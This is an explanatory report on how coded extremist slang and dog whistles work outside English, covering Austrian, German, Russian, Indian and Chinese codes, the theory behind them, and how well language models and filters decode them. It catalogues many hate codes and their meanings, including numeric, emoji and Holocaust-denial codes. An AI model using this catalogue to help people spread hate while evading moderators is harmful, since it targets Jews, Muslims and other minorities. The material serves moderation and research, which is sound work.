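# Detecting coded extremist slang and dog whistles outside English

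## What is coded extremist language, and what must a model do to detect it?

Coded extremist language is words, phrases, numbers and images that carry an extremist meaning for group members and a harmless meaning, or none, for everyone else. Extremists use it to recognise one another in public and to evade moderators and automated filters. Social networks need to detect it in posts, and developers of language models need to detect it in users' requests. Research has concentrated on English, but a code often depends on a particular country's history, spelling or even cooking.

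On 20 April 2020 an Austrian man posted a photograph of his lunch on his public Facebook profile, with the comment "Mittagessen heute!, Eiernockerl mit grünem Salat!" ("Lunch today! Egg dumplings with green salad!"). Egg dumplings are a popular dish in Austria, so the post looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know that 20 April is Adolf Hitler's birthday and that egg dumplings are reputed to have been his favourite meal. Insiders know both and see a birthday tribute. The jury also read the post as a tribute and found the man guilty under section 3g of the Verbotsgesetz, Austria's law against Nazi activity. The Supreme Court rejected his plea of nullity, according to the decision in the legal database Jusline.

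The fact-checking site Snopes, in *Was an Austrian Police Officer Sentenced to Prison for Posting a Photo*, dates the link between egg dumplings and Hitler to 1997, when the Holocaust denier Wolfgang Fröhlich theatrically reported himself to Viennese prosecutors for eating "Hitler's favorite dish" too often. By 2016 neo-Nazi sympathisers were posting photographs of the dish every 20 April. The code is still in use. MeinBezirk.at's *Gerichtsprozess* (2026) covers the conviction of a snack-bar owner in Tulln who had made egg dumplings his dish of the day on that date over several years.

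### Dog whistles and their neighbours

A **dog whistle** is an expression with an innocent meaning for the general public and a second, often hateful, meaning for an in-group. The dumpling post is one example, and another is the Swedish *kulturberikare* ("culture enricher"), literally a compliment for someone who adds to a country's culture. Åkerlund (2021), in *Dog whistling far-right code words*, traces its sarcastic use for immigrants to the neo-Nazi scene of the 1980s and 1990s, where neo-Nazis used it to mock anti-racists who had praised immigration for its food and folk dance.

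**Coded term** is the wider category, covering any word, number or symbol whose extremist meaning outsiders cannot tell from the term itself. Some coded terms have no innocent meaning. "Kigy", from the mainly English-language white-supremacist forum Stormfront, abbreviates "Klansman, I greet you", but outsiders see a meaningless string. In a talk abstract from the Australian National University (ANU), the speaker distinguishes such "nonsense codes" from "sense codes", which have an ordinary meaning as cover. (The speaker counts both as dog whistles; on the narrower definition only sense codes qualify.) The speaker argues that only sense codes can recruit newcomers, while nonsense codes just let existing insiders recognise each other. The difference also matters for detection. Once a moderator knows "Kigy", nearly every occurrence can be treated as extremist, but a moderator who knows about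 the dumplings will still find many posts that are only about food.

A **cryptolect** is a community's whole in-group vocabulary, including terms that are not hateful. In *IYKYK*, de Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025) studied the cryptolects of Stormfront and of Incels, a misogynist forum for men who describe themselves as involuntarily celibate. Both forums are overwhelmingly in English. On Incels, to "looksmaxx" is to improve one's appearance, which is harmless, while "going ER" is to commit a mass murder of women, after the killer Elliot Rodger. Both expressions mark the writer as a member. De Kock and colleagues asked their expert annotators whether seeing a word in a neutral setting would raise their expectation that its user belongs to the community, without mentioning hate.

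A **euphemism**, such as "passed away", softens something unpleasant, but everyone understands it the same way. The line between euphemisms and dog whistles is not always clear, and some people have an interest in blurring it. One Swedish slang dictionary that Åkerlund quotes, for example, defines *kulturberikare* as a nicer expression for a foreigner and omits the word's neo-Nazi past.

Finally, **disguised spelling** alters the sound, script or characters of a known offensive word so that filters miss it. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026), a study of coded language in Chinese customer reviews, takes its title from a harmless example, in which characters that literally read "newspaper eat" stand in for a similar-sounding "not tasty". The reader has to recover a word that everyone already knows. A program that restores normal spelling can often do that without any knowledge of extremists,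 but it can't detect *Eiernockerl*, which the man in Austria spelled correctly. A good score on disguised slurs is therefore weak evidence that a model can detect dog whistles, even within one language.

### One message, two audiences

The linguists Henderson and McCready argue in *Dogwhistles, Trust and Ideology* that every message carries both literal content and information about the speaker's persona, the kind of person the speaker is or wants to seem. Outsiders who hear a dog whistle understand only its literal content, while insiders also recognize the persona and sometimes use it to infer a further meaning.

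Henderson and McCready's two main examples are American. In 2003 George W. Bush spoke of "wonder-working power", a phrase from an evangelical hymn. Listeners who knew the hymn learned that he was, or wished to appear, one of them, but the meaning of the sentence didn't change. Henderson and McCready call this an identifying dog whistle. In 2014 the congressman Paul Ryan blamed a "tailspin of culture" in "our inner cities" for men not working. A listener who recognises what kind of speaker Ryan is hears "African American neighbourhoods", which changes the claim itself and makes this an enriching dog whistle. By the same reasoning, the dumpling post looks like an identifying dog whistle, because it still describes a lunch but insiders also learn what kind of person is eating it. *Kulturberikare* is enriching, because insiders understand "culture enrichers" to mean "immigrants", with a stereotype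 attached.

The theory comes with a formula for what a speaker gains socially from sending message m to listener L:

U(m, L) = Σ over personas p of [ P(p | m) + ν_S(p) · P(p | m) + ν_L(p) · P(p | m) ]

P(p | m) is the probability the listener assigns to the speaker having persona p after hearing m, and ν_S and ν_L are the values the speaker and listener place on that persona. An example with invented numbers shows why a speaker might prefer a dog whistle to an open declaration. Suppose the only persona is "admirer of Hitler", which the speaker and an insider each value at 1 and an outsider values at −5. An open declaration makes both listeners certain of the persona, so the speaker gets 1 × (1 + 1 + 1) = 3 from the insider and 1 × (1 + 1 − 5) = −3 from the outsider, for a total of zero. If a dog whistle leads the insider to assign the persona a probability of 0.9 and the outsider a probability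 of 0.05, the speaker gets 2.7 and −0.15, for a total of 2.55.

The advantage lasts only while outsiders don't understand the code. If their probability also rises to 0.9, the total returns to zero and the speaker has reason to look for a new code. *The utility of (political) dogwhistles* treats this as an idealised life cycle, in which the benefit users expect from a code is traded off against its deniability.

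Dog whistles are deniable because a speaker who is challenged can always claim to have meant only the literal reading, as Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues (2023) point out in *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns*. In their later book, *Signaling without Saying*, Henderson and McCready argue that dog whistles work primarily through social meaning, which is what a choice of words reveals about the speaker. They reject the views that dog whistles work like slurs or are ordinary implicatures, the inferences listeners draw from what a speaker literally said.

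If that is right, automated detection is difficult because insiders infer the hidden meaning from what they know about the speaker, while a classifier often has only a few lines of the speaker's text. Without its date, the dumpling post contains very little that a classifier could detect.

The philosopher Jennifer Saul, in *Dogwhistles* (Oxford University Press, 2024), divides dog whistles into overt codes, which some listeners consciously understand, and covert effects, which work on people without their awareness. Her example of an overt code is 88, which stands for "Heil Hitler" because H is the eighth letter of the alphabet. Her example of a covert effect is a 1988 American campaign advertisement that showed the face of a Black murderer and never mentioned race. Its pull on racially resentful voters began to fade after Jesse Jackson drew attention to the role of race in it. A covert effect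 has no secret message for a model to state, and the studies of decoding concern overt codes.

Some people also use a coded term without knowing its coded meaning. Åkerlund found a commenter on a Swedish personal blog cheerfully reporting that "the culture enrichers" had opened a shop nearby with a huge range of food. The commenter had picked up the term without learning its history, so an insider who inferred the commenter's persona from it would be wrong.

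### What "detection" covers

Researchers and companies use "detect" for at least six different tasks. The dumpling post can serve as a test case for all of them.

| Task | What the model has to work with | A correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising | The bare term *Eiernockerl* | It can carry a coded meaning |
| Finding | A long thread of posts | The lunch post is the one to look at |
| Decoding | The term, and perhaps some examples of its use | A tribute to Hitler on his birthday |
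| Disambiguation | The term in one particular text | Coded on this profile, ordinary on most menus |
| Discovery | A mass of posts and no list of codes | People have begun to post this dish every 20 April |
| Responding | A request that contains the code | No birthday caption for the admirer, a plain explanation for the teacher |

A model can do well on the task in one row and badly on the task in the next. Recognising a bare term is comparatively easy because somebody has already picked it out. De Kock and colleagues, who tested the two tasks separately, describe finding a term in a post as harder because the model must pass over the ordinary words around it.

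Decoding a term requires knowledge of its meaning as well as the ability to recognise it as extremist. In the same study, Meta's open model Llama 3.3 was the best of seven at classifying whether a word belonged to the Incels vocabulary, with an F1 of 80.0% (a score that penalises both misses and false alarms). When it had to define such words with no context, experts accepted only 44.7% of its definitions. With ten sample posts in the prompt, they accepted 90.3%. The F1 score and the acceptance rates measure different things and should not be subtracted from each other, but together they show how far a model's results depend on the task and the context provided. The errors can be serious. For example, the model defined "going ER" as extreme emotional distress or rage, omitting the reference to murder.

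Disambiguation is harder to define because the right answer may depend on facts outside the text. On 20 April 2026, a caterer in Bruckneudorf served egg dumplings to more than 80 children in a kindergarten and a primary school. In *Wenn Eiernockerl in der Schule den Magen verdrehen*, he told the newspaper Krone that he had flour and eggs left over after a busy Sunday and no delivery until Tuesday. A restaurant in Villach that offered the dish on the same day told 5 Minuten, for *Eklat* (2026), that it cooks the dish once a month and had not looked at the date. Both the dish and the date match the Tulln snack bar case exactly. A menu is not enough to determine whether someone intended to promote Nazism and made that intention public, which is what the judicial authorities told Krone decides a case.

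Some studies do not separate coded uses of a term from literal ones. Mendelsohn and colleagues counted racial dog whistles in a century of US Congress speeches by matching strings from their English glossary, and they state that their count does not distinguish the two. Åkerlund used a slower method with her Swedish material, reading the search results herself and discarding literal uses, such as a small town's praise for its "culturally enriching" museum. Even people who know a language well can confuse the two. In a Swedish hunting forum, one member advised another to "enrich" a dog pen with things to play with, and a third at first took the word for the code.

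Discovery differs from all of these because there is nothing to look up. A lexicon lists coded terms with their meanings and targets, but it contains only what outsiders have already noticed, and researchers outside the group may never have heard of a term in use today. Mendelsohn and colleagues therefore ran two experiments on GPT-3, a model long since superseded. They gave it English dog whistles and asked what they meant, and separately asked it to come up with dog whistles itself.

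A model probably needs to decode a term well to respond sensibly, but decoding is far from enough. A language model can refuse a request it classifies as harmful, and many services add a guard model, a separate classifier that screens inputs and outputs. Either safeguard can miss a code that the underlying model can explain. GPT-3 stated hidden meanings far more often when the prompt defined dog whistles and hinted that the term had a secret sense, but a user who wants a cheerful caption for a plate of dumplings on 20 April will give no such hint. The opposite failure is to refuse a teacher or moderator who asks what the dumplings mean.

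### Precision, recall and F1

Researchers score most of these tasks on an evaluation set, a collection of examples labelled as coded or innocent. Suppose the set holds 100 posts, 20 of them coded, and a model flags 25.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coded posts | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Innocent posts | 10 | 70 | 80 |

**Precision** is the share of flagged posts that are coded, here 15 of 25, or 60%. **Recall** is the share of coded posts that the model flagged, here 15 of 20, or 75%. **F1** is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75), or 66.7%. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values, so a model cannot get a good F1 with high recall alone. A model that flags all 100 posts has a recall of 100%, a precision of 20% and an F1 of 33.3%.

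**Macro-F1** is the plain average of the F1 scores for each class. For the innocent class, the model's precision is 70 of 75 and its recall is 70 of 80, which gives an F1 of 90.3%. Averaging this with the coded class's 66.7% gives 78.5%. The innocent posts are easier to classify and raise the figure by almost twelve points, so a macro-F1 is not comparable with an F1 for the coded class. Plain accuracy is even more misleading, because a model that never flags anything classifies 80 of 100 posts correctly, while its macro-F1 is 44.4%.

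Precision also depends on how common coded posts are in the material. If the same 20 coded posts were mixed with 8,000 innocent ones and the model made errors at the same rates, it would still catch 15 but would wrongly flag 1,000, and its precision would fall from 60% to about 1.5%. Evaluation sets usually contain a much larger share of coded posts than a real platform does, so their precision figures tend to overstate how precise the model would be on that platform.

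The best model can depend on the measure used. When the Chinese review study asked several models whether a review contained coded language (commercial slang, not extremist), Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest recall, the small Qwen2.5-7B the highest precision and DeepSeek-V3.2 the highest F1. De Kock and colleagues found that adding sample posts to the prompt raised recall for most models on both English forums but lowered precision. That may be acceptable if moderators read every flagged post, but a system that deletes flagged posts automatically would delete more innocent ones.

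## How are extremist codes formed in different languages?

A reader can work out some codes without help, such as a number whose digits stand for letters. Others depend on a pun in a foreign language or a quarrel in one country's politics, and a few have no known origin, so a reader who hasn't seen them before can't work them out. How a group makes a code therefore affects what a model has to know to decode it, and whether the clue remains after translation into English, the language researchers have mostly worked in.

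### Letters turned into numbers

The simplest numeric codes replace each letter of an abbreviation with its position in the alphabet. Converting the numbers back to letters is easy, but a reader also has to know what phrase the letters stand for.

| Code | Letter by letter | Meaning | Does it work in English? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 1 = A, 8 = H | Adolf Hitler | Yes, a name keeps its initials |
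| 88 | 8 = H, 8 = H | "Heil Hitler" | Yes, English speakers leave the greeting in German |
| 444 | 4 = D, 4 = D, 4 = D | "Deutschland den Deutschen" ("Germany for the Germans") | No, the English slogan would give 7, 6, 20, 7 |

The codes 18 (Adolf Hitler) and 88 (Heil Hitler) replace initials with their positions in the Latin alphabet, so they work across languages that use it. Russian speakers also need the Latin spelling to decode 88, because in Cyrillic the two words begin with the twenty-third and fourth letters. The code 444 comes from German. The news site Worldcrunch, which published a glossary of far-right symbols on German-language TikTok, explains that it stands for the three Ds in "Deutschland den Deutschen". The English translation, "Germany for the Germans", doesn't have those initials. Translation software will probably leave the digits unchanged, so an English-speaking moderator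 sees 444 with nothing to link it to the slogan.

In the code 1488, 88 stands for the greeting "Heil Hitler" and 14 refers to the number of words in an American neo-Nazi's slogan about securing a future for white children. Few translations of the slogan would have exactly fourteen words, and German users have adopted the number unchanged.

Some number codes stand for false claims instead of letters. Antisemites use 109 for the claim that 109 countries have expelled Jews, and 271 for the claim that the Nazis killed no more than 271,000. *"109", "271", емотиконка на кутия сок*, on the Bulgarian news site Actualno, cites reporting by the German broadcaster ARD that traces the 271,000 figure to a list of death certificates in the Arolsen Archives. The list covers only certificates that relatives of concentration camp prisoners requested after 1949. The Nazis murdered between 5.29 million and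 just over six million Jews.

One TikTok video with almost 50,000 likes invited viewers to try 271 times to guess what "hanta" means in a certain language. The language is Hebrew, and the video alludes to a conspiracy theory that blames Jews for hantavirus infections on a ship. The number alludes to Holocaust deniers' false claim that only 271,000 Jews were killed. A translation preserves the number, but readers who don't know that claim will just find it an odd choice.

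All these numbers also have innocent uses. An 18 at the end of a username, for example, may be an age. Sometimes the surrounding text removes most of the doubt. *Trend Nationalsozialismus*, from Belltower.News, a German site that covers the far right, describes a video about "A.H." in the First World War from an account named "rudolf.hess18", after Hitler's deputy.

### Emojis and harmless objects

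German law gives extremists a strong reason to replace Nazi symbols. The criminal code forbids spreading the swastika, the Hitler salute and certain SS and SA slogans, including online, according to *Rechts. Extrem. Online* (2025), teaching material from the German online-safety initiative klicksafe. The Times of Israel's *How Germany's far-right uses emojis and fashion to sidestep ban* recounts that the rock band KISS had to use a different logo in Germany because its last two letters looked too much like the SS runes. Extremists now use two lightning-bolt emojis in place of those runes.

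The law can't fully explain such codes, since American white nationalists use them without any comparable ban. VOX-Pol's *Use of Coded Language by Far-Right Extremists Online* (2025), by Francesca Gentile and Isabella Gomez O'Keefe, links the codes of far-right TikTok accounts to evading the platform's moderation and marking who belongs to the group.

A picture can be linked to its coded meaning in several ways. The examples below come from Worldcrunch's glossary and Belltower.News' *Versteckte Botschaften*, a list of emoji codes in the German far-right scene.

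| Emoji | Coded meaning | Link | Knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two lightning bolts | The SS | Shape of the runes | Nazi history |
| Juice box | Jews | English "juice" resembles "Jews" | English sounds |
| Glass of milk | White superiority | Claims about lactose tolerance and "Nordic ancestry" | Racist pseudo-biology |
| Ballpoint pen | Holocaust denial | False claim that Anne Frank's diary is a forgery | A conspiracy theory |
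| Airplane | Deportation from Germany | Means of transport | Current German politics |
| Kiwi | Hostility to transgender people | Unclear | Previous acquaintance |

To decode the pen emoji, a reader may have to know that researchers who worked on the diary left notes in ballpoint, and that deniers misread those notes as proof of forgery. A model that has read about the forgery claim might also work out the meaning. klicksafe also lists the kiwi among the emojis that the far right has reinterpreted, but the fruit has no clear connection to its coded meaning, so a model can only have memorised it.

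German users have also adopted the juice box emoji, even though it relies on an English pun between "juice" and "Jews" that doesn't work with the German words, *Saft* and *Juden*. According to the Actualno article, one TikTok post quoted the Nazi propaganda minister Joseph Goebbels with the emoji in place of the word *Jude*. A German reader has to get from the picture to "juice", then to "Jews", and then back to the German word.

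A post can also combine several codes. VOX-Pol's *Hate in Small Portions* (2026), by Wyn Brodersen and Maik Fielitz, opens with a video that a local politician from the far-right party Alternative für Deutschland (AfD) shared in February 2026. The video's text was a question about whether elites drink children's blood and "an Austrian painter" was right about them, with a juice box emoji next to the word "elite". The painter is Hitler, the emoji identifies the elite as Jews, and together they revive the medieval legend that Jews murder children for their blood. None of this is stated in the wording, and a model that misses the emoji would find only a bizarre question about elites.

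The artists Ana Zibelnik and Jakob Ganslmeier have collected such codes for eight years. In three days of searching German-language TikTok, they found more than 1,800 accounts pushing dog whistles to mainstream audiences, according to Worldcrunch. *Visual Dogwhistles in Social Media Narratives* (Ganslmeier, 2026) describes an archive of more than 50,000 TikTok videos and images that Ganslmeier gathered over five years from far-right accounts and related communities, but it doesn't give the number of accounts. Worldcrunch doesn't explain what an account had to contain to be counted, so the 1,800 figure suggests that such accounts are easy to find but is a poor basis for estimating how many exist.

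The archive also has no matching sample of ordinary accounts. It shows that far-right users post glasses of milk, but not what share of milk emojis on TikTok are coded, which a moderator would need to know before flagging them. Ganslmeier similarly says that a milk emoji is unsuspicious in a recipe but suspicious among runes, German flags and an 88. The artists don't present the definitions in their glossary as fixed, and they warn that "each of these symbols could mean something else by next week".

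Some of Ganslmeier's material contains no single coded symbol to look up. Video compilations titled "Defend Europe" show Neuschwanstein Castle, Versailles and Nordic fjords in quick succession to evoke a superior European homeland, but each image is innocuous on its own. Clothing can be just as hard to interpret. The German brand Thor Steinar uses a rune as its logo, and the Bundestag bans people from wearing the brand, although the company denies any right-wing association. The Times of Israel notes that a Norse symbol or tattoo usually does not indicate its wearer's politics.

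Platforms do react to codes once they become well known. "Never lose your smile", for example, alludes to the grinning skull of the SS Death's Head units, and TikTok shows a warning about Holocaust misinformation to users who search for the phrase. Worldcrunch found that a slight misspelling bypassed the warning and led to accounts with the SS skull as their profile picture. Users had disguised the spelling of a dog whistle, so a filter would have to restore the original phrase and also identify its coded meaning.

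### Neutral-sounding policy words

The German word *Remigration* literally means "migrating back" and sounds like a technical term from demography. *Dog-whistle politics in far-right discourse* (Langer, Hartleb and Schiebel, 2026) examines its use in *Remigration: Ein Vorschlag* ("Remigration: A Proposal"), a 2024 book by Martin Sellner. Sellner co-founded the Austrian branch of the Identitarian Movement, a far-right organisation that wants ethnic groups to remain separate. He advocates the forced or incentivised "return" of immigrants who are not ethnically European and of their descendants, whatever their citizenship, even though descendants born in Europe never migrated there.

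The idea of *remigration* first gained political support in France, where Éric Zemmour endorsed it in his 2022 presidential campaign. In Germany it became notorious after the investigative outlet Correctiv exposed, in January 2024, a meeting held near Potsdam the year before. Sellner, AfD politicians and others at the meeting had reportedly discussed expelling "non-assimilated" immigrants and their descendants, including citizens. Large demonstrations followed, and a jury chose *Remigration* as Germany's misnomer of the year for 2023.

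The AfD then put "remigration" in its manifesto for the 2025 federal election, where the word refers to a "catalogue of measures" and the surrounding text mentions deporting people without residency rights. Austria's Freedom Party (FPÖ) had already demanded an EU Commissioner for Remigration in 2024. Voters who take the AfD's wording at face value see a strict but familiar deportation policy, while readers of Sellner may understand the word to cover citizens as well. In Henderson and McCready's terms, this would make it an enriching dog whistle, because the wider meaning changes who has to leave.

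Langer and colleagues call the AfD's legal-sounding language a textbook example of Sellner's technique. They read Sellner's book closely by hand and selected excerpts to illustrate recurring themes, which is a good way to show what he proposes. But they didn't ask voters how they understand the word, so the share who hear the wider meaning is unknown.

The history of *Remigration* also shows that speakers do not always abandon a code once outsiders understand it. After January 2024, Germans who followed the news knew about the wider meaning, yet the parties used the word more openly. One explanation is that outsiders' attitudes had changed. In Henderson and McCready's formula, a speaker can keep using a code that outsiders understand if enough listeners stop minding the persona it conveys. Leutgeb, Doppllinger and Zuliani (2026), in *Kalkulierte Ambivalenz im digitalen Raum*, describe this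 kind of deliberate ambiguity as a strategy for shifting the limits of what people can say in public.

The German word *Remigration* is almost unchanged in English, as "remigration", and sounds just as neutral. To decode it, a model needs to know German and Austrian politics since about 2023. Belltower.News explains the airplane emoji as a demand for *Remigration*, so a model has to decode the emoji first and then the word.

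Other words in Sellner's book translate less well. Langer and colleagues render *Überfremdung* as "cultural infiltration" or, more literally, "overforeignization". Nationalist agitators were using the word by the late nineteenth century, and it was used heavily under the Nazis, but neither English version conveys this history. Langer and colleagues also treat *Mainstream-Medien* ("mainstream media") and *Identitätspolitik* ("identity politics") as potential dog whistles for antisemitic myths about a hidden elite. Their reading of Sellner may well be right, but plenty of people who have never heard of him use both words, so a filter that flagged these words would have very low precision.

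### One group's name for another

In Russian, *chekh* means "Czech", but it is also a derogatory word for a Chechen. The Russian names for the two groups begin with the same sounds, so speakers can use an existing word as the insult. In *Reducing Unintended Identity Bias in Russian Hate Speech Detection*, Zueva, Kabirova and Kalaidin (2020) list it among 214 Russian words connected with groups that often suffer abuse. They worked for VK, Russia's largest social network, and studied ordinary abusive comments, so their evidence doesn't tie the word to organised extremists. They define it only briefly, without an example or a date.

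To understand the code, a reader needs to know that the names for Czechs and Chechens sound alike in Russian and that Chechens face hostility in Russia. Translation into English removes the code and leaves a correct sentence about Czechs, with nothing to make a moderator suspicious, unlike a stray 444 or an unexplained kiwi. French uses *Suédois* ("Swede") as a similar substitute.

Short texts make disambiguation even harder. The 100,000 comments that Zueva and colleagues collected averaged 26 characters, about the length of "the Czechs are here again". They wanted to stop a classifier from flagging harmless comments just for mentioning a minority. One of their remedies was to hide the listed words from the classifier half of the time during training. That makes sense for *evrei* ("Jew"), which is not hostile in itself, but hiding *chekh* may remove the only clue to the target.

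Indian politicians use "Bangladeshi" in a comparable way. According to India Hate Lab's *Hate Speech Events in India* (2025), leaders of the Hindu far right and the ruling Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) apply it to Indian Muslims, particularly those of Bengali origin from West Bengal or Assam, falsely labelling citizens as illegal foreigners. India Hate Lab, a project of a Washington think tank that monitors organised hate, documented 1,318 in-person hate speech events in 2025 and found the "Bangladeshi infiltrator" trope in 192 speeches.

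The word "Bangladeshi" is the same in English, but an English reader will take it for a nationality. The right reading depends on whether the people described are citizens of Bangladesh, which may not be clear from the speech. India Hate Lab also calls the word a slur, which suggests that many Indians now recognise the second meaning and that speakers can less easily deny it.

### Compounds aimed at Muslims in India

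Hindu nationalists also coin terms by putting a noun in front of *jihad* to accuse Muslims of a secret campaign in that area of life. "Love jihad" is the baseless claim that Muslim men trick Hindu women into marriage to convert them. "*Thook* jihad", from the Hindi word for "spit", is the equally baseless claim that Muslims spit in food they serve to Hindus. India Hate Lab lists more than a dozen such compounds, including "fertilizer jihad", a supposed plot by Muslim farmers to ruin the soil. Nearly half of the speeches it documented in 2025 (656) referred to conspiracy theories of this kind.

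These examples come from India but are not strictly Hindi. The speeches took place in 21 states and two other territories. India Hate Lab searched for them using keywords in several regional languages, and it gives the terms in Latin letters. Several of the compounds are code-mixed, combining an English noun with an Arabic religious term long used in Indian languages.

Most "jihad" compounds are not dog whistles in the narrow sense. "Love jihad" has no innocent meaning for the general public, and even someone who has never heard it will suspect hostility towards Muslims. But an outsider needs to know Indian politics to understand the specific accusation. Translating the term into English changes little, since half of it is already English. Unlike a code such as the kiwi, the compounds share a formula, so a model that has understood five of them should have a fair chance of decoding a sixth.

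The 656 speeches also do not measure how common dog whistles are. India Hate Lab writes that dog whistling is common at the events it monitors but hard to identify and verify with certainty. Its figures are therefore more reliable for the open formulas than for hints that only part of the crowd understood.

In Arabic, *jihad* and *shaheed* ("martyr") are ordinary religious words. A filter that treated the word *jihad* itself as a warning sign would therefore flag non-extremist uses, and platforms have struggled to moderate *shaheed*. Readers need to know the religion as well as the politics to interpret these words.

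### Sound-alike characters in Chinese

Many Chinese characters share a pronunciation or differ only in tone, so a writer can spell an offensive word with harmless characters. *Cracking the Code* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 母狗 (*mǔ gǒu*, literally "female dog"), an insult equivalent to "bitch". Users replace it with 亩篝 (*mǔ gōu*), a meaningless combination of the characters for a unit of land and a bamboo basket. The restaurant reviewers who turned "not tasty" into "newspaper eat" used the same method.

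A Chinese speaker can undo this disguised spelling by reading the characters aloud. Translating them into English loses the intended word, because translation relies on the characters' meaning and discards their sound.

Wei and colleagues drew their Chinese examples from ToxiCN, a collection of posts about gender, race, region and sexuality from the platforms Zhihu and Tieba. The posts contain ordinary online abuse with no particular link to organised extremists, but they show other methods that extremists could use. One is abbreviation, as in "txl", the initials of *tóngxìngliàn* ("homosexuality") in pinyin, the standard way of writing Chinese sounds in Latin letters. A reader who doesn't know pinyin would find "txl" as opaque as Stormfront's "Kigy".

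Irony comes closer to a true dog whistle. The expression 小仙女 ("little fairy") was originally a compliment for a beautiful woman, but Chinese internet users now often use it with contempt for women. An English translation conveys only the compliment, so a reader has to know how people currently use the phrase. The Swedish "culture enricher" works the same way.

Codes can be hard to sort by how they are formed, since a single post can combine methods, such as a pun and irony. When Wei and colleagues asked three annotators to assign 200 of the Chinese posts to eleven categories, the annotators agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.43 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance).

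### Codes that cross borders

Some extremists who write in other languages use codes based on English. On German-language TikTok, Worldcrunch found "Have a Totally Joyful Day", a greeting whose initials TJD stand for "Total Jewish Death". Translating the greeting into German changes its initials, so a moderator who reads everything in German translation would see only good wishes, the reverse of the problem with 444.

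"The Painter" is another English import. Belltower.News counted roughly 10,000 TikTok posts that used this name for Hitler, who had failed as an artist before he entered politics. Variants include "the Austrian painter" and "the Germany guy", and captions often add that he "was right", referring to the murder of the Jews. One such post came from a Chinese-language gaming account, which marked 20 April with a Hitler character and a birthday cake in the video game *Animal Crossing*. The code is easier to translate than most because it refers to Hitler's biography, which doesn't depend on the language.

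Extremist codes that spread across languages tend to refer to Nazi history or rely on English. Local codes are more likely to name a local party or minority, or to abbreviate a local slogan. For example, German users post a blue heart to show support for the AfD, but elsewhere the symbol usually has no political meaning. Both kinds of code often appear on the same profile, which makes it easy to overestimate a model. A model that recognises 88, the juice box and "the Austrian painter" on a German account may have learned all three from English texts, so this is weak evidence that it can detect a German code such as 444.

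## How well do models decode such language in English?

Developers train most language models on more English than any other language, and journalists, researchers and wiki editors have publicly explained hundreds of English codes. A model that fails on English codes will probably not do better on Hindi or Russian ones, so English scores are a useful baseline. These scores vary a lot with the task, the community and the wording of the prompt.

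### Explaining a term that someone has already picked out

The first large test used the English glossary that Mendelsohn and colleagues compiled from academic work, press coverage, blogs and wikis. It has 340 dog whistles, mostly American. Of these, 193 are formal, meaning a mainstream politician might say them (such as "family values"), and 147 come from informal online conversation.

Mendelsohn and colleagues tested a version of GPT-3 that predates ChatGPT. They put each of 480 forms of dog whistles into twelve prompts, and the first author read all 5,760 answers. When the prompt neither defined dog whistles nor contained the word "secretly", GPT-3 gave the hidden meaning in only 8.5% of its answers. Adding "secretly" raised this to 29.6%, adding a definition raised it to 43.7%, and adding both raised it to 54.3%. GPT-3 gave at least one right answer for 80.3% of the dog whistles, but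 often only after a hint.

GPT-3's accuracy also varied widely by type of dog whistle. It correctly explained formal dog whistles in 56.0% of answers and informal ones in 29.4%. Among the three largest groups in the glossary, it did best on racist dog whistles (53.2%), followed by antisemitic (46.2%) and transphobic ones (22.9%). It was right in 61.8% of answers about people or institutions that stand for a whole group, such as George Soros for Jews. That fell to 26.1% for group labels that, like the kiwi emoji, give no clue to their meaning, such as the company names that white supremacists on the forum 4chan substituted for slurs.

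Mendelsohn and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 may have learned the coded terms it could explain from extremists' own posts or from articles that expose the codes. They couldn't separate the effects of the two, though GPT-3 did well on several racist terms that outsiders discuss widely, such as "inner city". If it learned mainly from the articles, models should struggle in languages where few people have written explanations of local codes, even if extremists post plenty in those languages.

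### Coded and ordinary uses in a text

Testing a model on a term alone is artificial, since moderators usually see the whole post. As a proof of concept, Mendelsohn and colleagues gave GPT-4 five real English texts. It correctly explained "cosmopolitan elite", which refers to Jews, and Paul Ryan's use of "inner cities". It flagged "did you see Kyle?", which sounds like the Nazi slogan "Sieg Heil", as possibly white supremacist, but made up a connection to a hand sign. Five texts are too few to estimate an error rate.

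They also tested Perspective API, Google's widely used toxicity filter, on 7,665 English sentences. They took hateful templates such as "___ are disgusting" and filled the gap with a group's ordinary name, a slur or a dog whistle. Perspective rated the versions with dog whistles as less toxic on average than those with ordinary names, for racist, antisemitic and transphobic terms alike. Some of those lower ratings are reasonable, because "Thugs are disgusting" may be a racist remark or a remark about thugs, and the template gives no further context.

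Kruk, Marchini and colleagues (2024), in *Silent Signals, Loud Impact*, ran a larger comparison on 100 English examples, half of which contained a dog whistle. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mixtral and Gemini, all from 2023 or early 2024, against 62 lay people recruited online. The task was to detect whether a dog whistle was present, identify it and define it. The table gives F1 scores in per cent. "Zero-shot" means the prompt contained no solved examples.

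| Task | Lay people | GPT-4, zero-shot | Gemini, with solved examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a dog whistle present? | 64.8 | 85.7 | 88.3 |
| Which expression is it? | 33.6 | 48.0 | 76.0 |
| What does it mean? | 29.7 | 37.1 | 73.5 |

GPT-4 could usually tell that a text contained coded language, but it often picked out a phrase that was merely provocative. Scoring only whether it detected coded language would have hidden these errors. The lay people did worse than the models on nearly every measure, even though they chose terms and definitions from a list of options. The test was fairly easy, because half of the innocent texts contained no suspicious word.

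Kruk and colleagues then made the task easier. They gave the model a term, its coded meaning and up to ten sentences containing the term, and asked which sentences used it in that sense. They repeated the question and kept only the answers that were the same every time. On 124 hand-labelled examples of 13 dog whistles, GPT-4's precision reached 96.2%, but recall fell.

GPT-4 identified coded uses well enough for Kruk and colleagues to build a dataset with it. They started from a keyword search, based on Mendelsohn and colleagues' glossary, that had found more than seven million possible dog whistles in Reddit comments and speeches in the US Congress. They sampled just over 100,000 of these, ran GPT-4 three times on each and kept 16,550 examples that it consistently labelled as coded, covering 298 different dog whistles.

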